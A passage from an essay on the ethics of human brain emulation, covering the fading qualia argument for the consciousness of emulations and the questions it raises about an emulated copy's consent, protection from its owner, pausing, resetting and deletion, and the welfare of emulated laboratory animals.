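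2. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. The rest of her brain carries on as before, so she behaves as before.
3. They continue until only chips remain. She still praises the red kettle, but by the initial assumption she now feels nothing.
4. Her experience must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way.
5. If it vanished at once, swapping one neuron back and forth would turn her whole experience of the kettle on and off. No known basic law of nature has a jump like that.
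6. If it faded, then halfway through she would see pale pink while sincerely insisting on bright red. She would be thinking as clearly as ever and be wrong about almost everything she experienced.
7. Both outcomes are implausible, so the chip brain probably has experiences too.

A follow-up argument addresses the possibility that the chip brain sees blue where she sees red. If so, there must be two brains that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but see noticeably different colours. Surgeons could install the chip version of that tenth in her head as a spare, with a switch. Each flip would change the colour she sees when she looks at the kettle, yet she would never notice, because all her judgements would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

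The main objection is that the argument relies on the designer's judgement of her own experience in the one situation where it is worthless as evidence, because the chips guarantee that she will report bright red whether or not she still sees it. Chalmers relies on the principle that clear-headed people are generally right about what they experience. But everyone who has confirmed that principle had a brain made of neurons, and the dispute is about whether it holds without them.

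Searle described a more disturbing version, in which the patient notices that she is going blind and tries to say so, but hears her own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, so nothing in her brain could correspond to panic. This is a good reply to Searle's version, but it doesn't answer a sceptic who thinks her experience fades without her noticing.

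Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to avoid positing a halfway person with faded colours. He suggests that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, so each part's contribution depends on the rest, and that some brains may be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. He calls his reliance on the holistic structure the greatest weakness of his reply.

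The designer's copy would be a program rather than a brain made of chips. Chalmers extends his argument about chips to programs by replacing the chips with tiny clerks, then letting the clerks take over one another's tasks until a single clerk does everything and keeps written records of each neuron's state. That clerk is much like a processor with a memory. Supporters of integrated information theory would say that experience disappears as the clerks merge, because one clerk with records has a different physical organisation from billions of parts that act on one another. So someone could accept that the chip brain is conscious and still doubt that the program is. The argument also covers only exact duplicates, and a real copy would leave out some of the brain's detail.

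No known experiment can decide between these views, because they predict the same behaviour. The first heading of *AI and Consciousness* begins "Experts Do Not Know and You Do Not Know".

### What the designer can agree to

If the copy has experiences, it has moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* gives the example of kicking a dog, which is wrong even with the owner's permission because it harms the dog. Similarly, a contract between the designer and her employer wouldn't settle what either of them may do to the copy.

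Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant respect, and that some possible AIs wouldn't differ from humans in any such respect. A faithful emulation is an obvious candidate for such an AI, and Linssen and Koene think it might have a claim to human rights. A biological naturalist would answer that the copy does differ in a relevant respect, because it feels nothing.

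Suppose the designer signs a contract that lets the employer scan her brain after death and use her copies for ten years. The employer could ignore personal identity as long as only skill mattered, but whether she can commit the copies to this work depends partly on it. If a copy is the same person, she agreed on her own behalf. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, notes that people in that position could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the scan. If a copy is a new person, it never agreed to anything, and she had no right to promise its labour, just as a mother has no right to sign an employment contract for her adult daughter.

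A person's signed consent to being scanned wouldn't be enough to commit her copy to work, even if the copy is the same person. She could resign from her old job, so a copy that can't resign has lost a right she had. She also couldn't have known when she signed what it is like to wake up as the third of five copies. A decent employer would start the copy, explain the situation and ask whether it wants the work.

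An employer can cheat by restoring a copy that says no to the moment before the question and asking again in different words, which is impossible with a human applicant. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of getting a yes, the chance of at least one yes in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The copy that says yes won't remember the refusals. Its consent would be meaningful only if the first answer counted and somebody outside the company kept the record.

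### Who protects the copy from its owner?

Whoever controls the copy's computer would control its surroundings, its memories and whether it survives. Chomanski compares this to a remote-controlled implant that can change a person's mood and intelligence or kill them. He imagines a genie who will let a frozen embryo grow up only if it has such an implant and one man holds the control. Accepting seems fine in a world where everybody is reliably just, but monstrous in a world of sadists. Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to create such copies depends on how well institutions can prevent abuse of this power.

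In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed giving emulated people strict privacy protection, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Chomanski objects that the officials who enforced these rules would be as fallible as the employers. He cites studies in which investigations by child protection services made no difference to children's wellbeing. He would rather let copies spend their earnings on competing protection agencies, or choose which country's laws they live under, so that somebody profits from keeping them safe.

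His solution works less well for the copies that most need it. An employer who controls the hardware can stop a copy from contacting an agency or moving its data. If Hanson is right that copying drives wages down to the minimum a copy will accept, most copies would also have little money left for protection. A copy that owned its hardware would at least have something to bargain with.

### Pausing, resetting and multiplying

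Death is normally bad partly because it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg points out that an emulation can also suffer a "partial death", in which it is destroyed and then restored from a backup that lacks its latest memories.

A pause is the mildest case. If the employer saves the copy's state on Friday and restarts it on Monday, the copy loses no memories and notices only that the date has changed. A pause of thirty years would be much worse, because everyone it knew might be dead. But a duty never to pause a copy would cost about $350 million a year, at djbinder's estimate of $40,000 an hour. A promised restart date seems a reasonable compromise. Gizmodo also raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time, so that it can take part in ordinary society.

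The harm of a reset depends on how much it erases. Resetting the copy after it has compared two sketches erases a few minutes of memory, an amount people often forget anyway. Resetting it after a year would erase friendships, new skills and perhaps a change of mind about working for this employer. The employer would have a motive to reset any copy that became tired or discontented, and customers would not know.

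If the employer starts five copies of the designer on Monday and deletes four on Friday, one view is that she has lost very little, because she continues in the fifth. The other is that four people have died, each with a week of memories that nobody else has. BioEdge asks whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies remain, and whether repeated deletion respects its dignity. The copies would be identical only at the start, so the case for treating them as separate people grows stronger the longer they run. The employer could avoid having to decide by saving all five, which would be practical because storing a copy costs far less than running it.

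### Damaged copies and laboratory animals

The first copy to run well would probably follow many that didn't. Modellers would try different parameters, and some versions might be confused, in pain or unable to sleep. Carboncopies lists discarding such imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of developing a working one. The obvious response to a version in distress is to pause it at once and keep the file, in case somebody can repair it later. Researchers would also need to reconsider tests such as secretly making a copy drunk or short of sleep to see which mistakes it makes. These are useful checks on a model, but they are also experiments on somebody who hasn't agreed to them.

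Animals will be emulated before humans, and Sandberg recommends assuming that any emulated animal "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treating it accordingly. Researchers would give an emulated mouse the same care they owe a laboratory mouse. They could also block its pain signals completely, since it is software, but a mouse without pain would behave differently and be less useful for checking the model.

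People who think software can't feel anything may see this principle as a pointless restriction on research that could help real patients. It would restrict work on the simplest models only slightly, however, because an emulated fly would get no more protection than a living one, and most countries give flies almost none. Others think the principle is too weak. According to Chomanski, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to ban research on artificial consciousness outright, because its creators might cause suffering on an enormous scale without being able to recognise it.

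Existing law would do little to protect emulated animals. Chomanski notes that the main American animal welfare statute excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. Emulated mice can't hire a protection agency, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The money would encourage people to look for abused mice, but he admits it would also give them a financial interest in the abuse.
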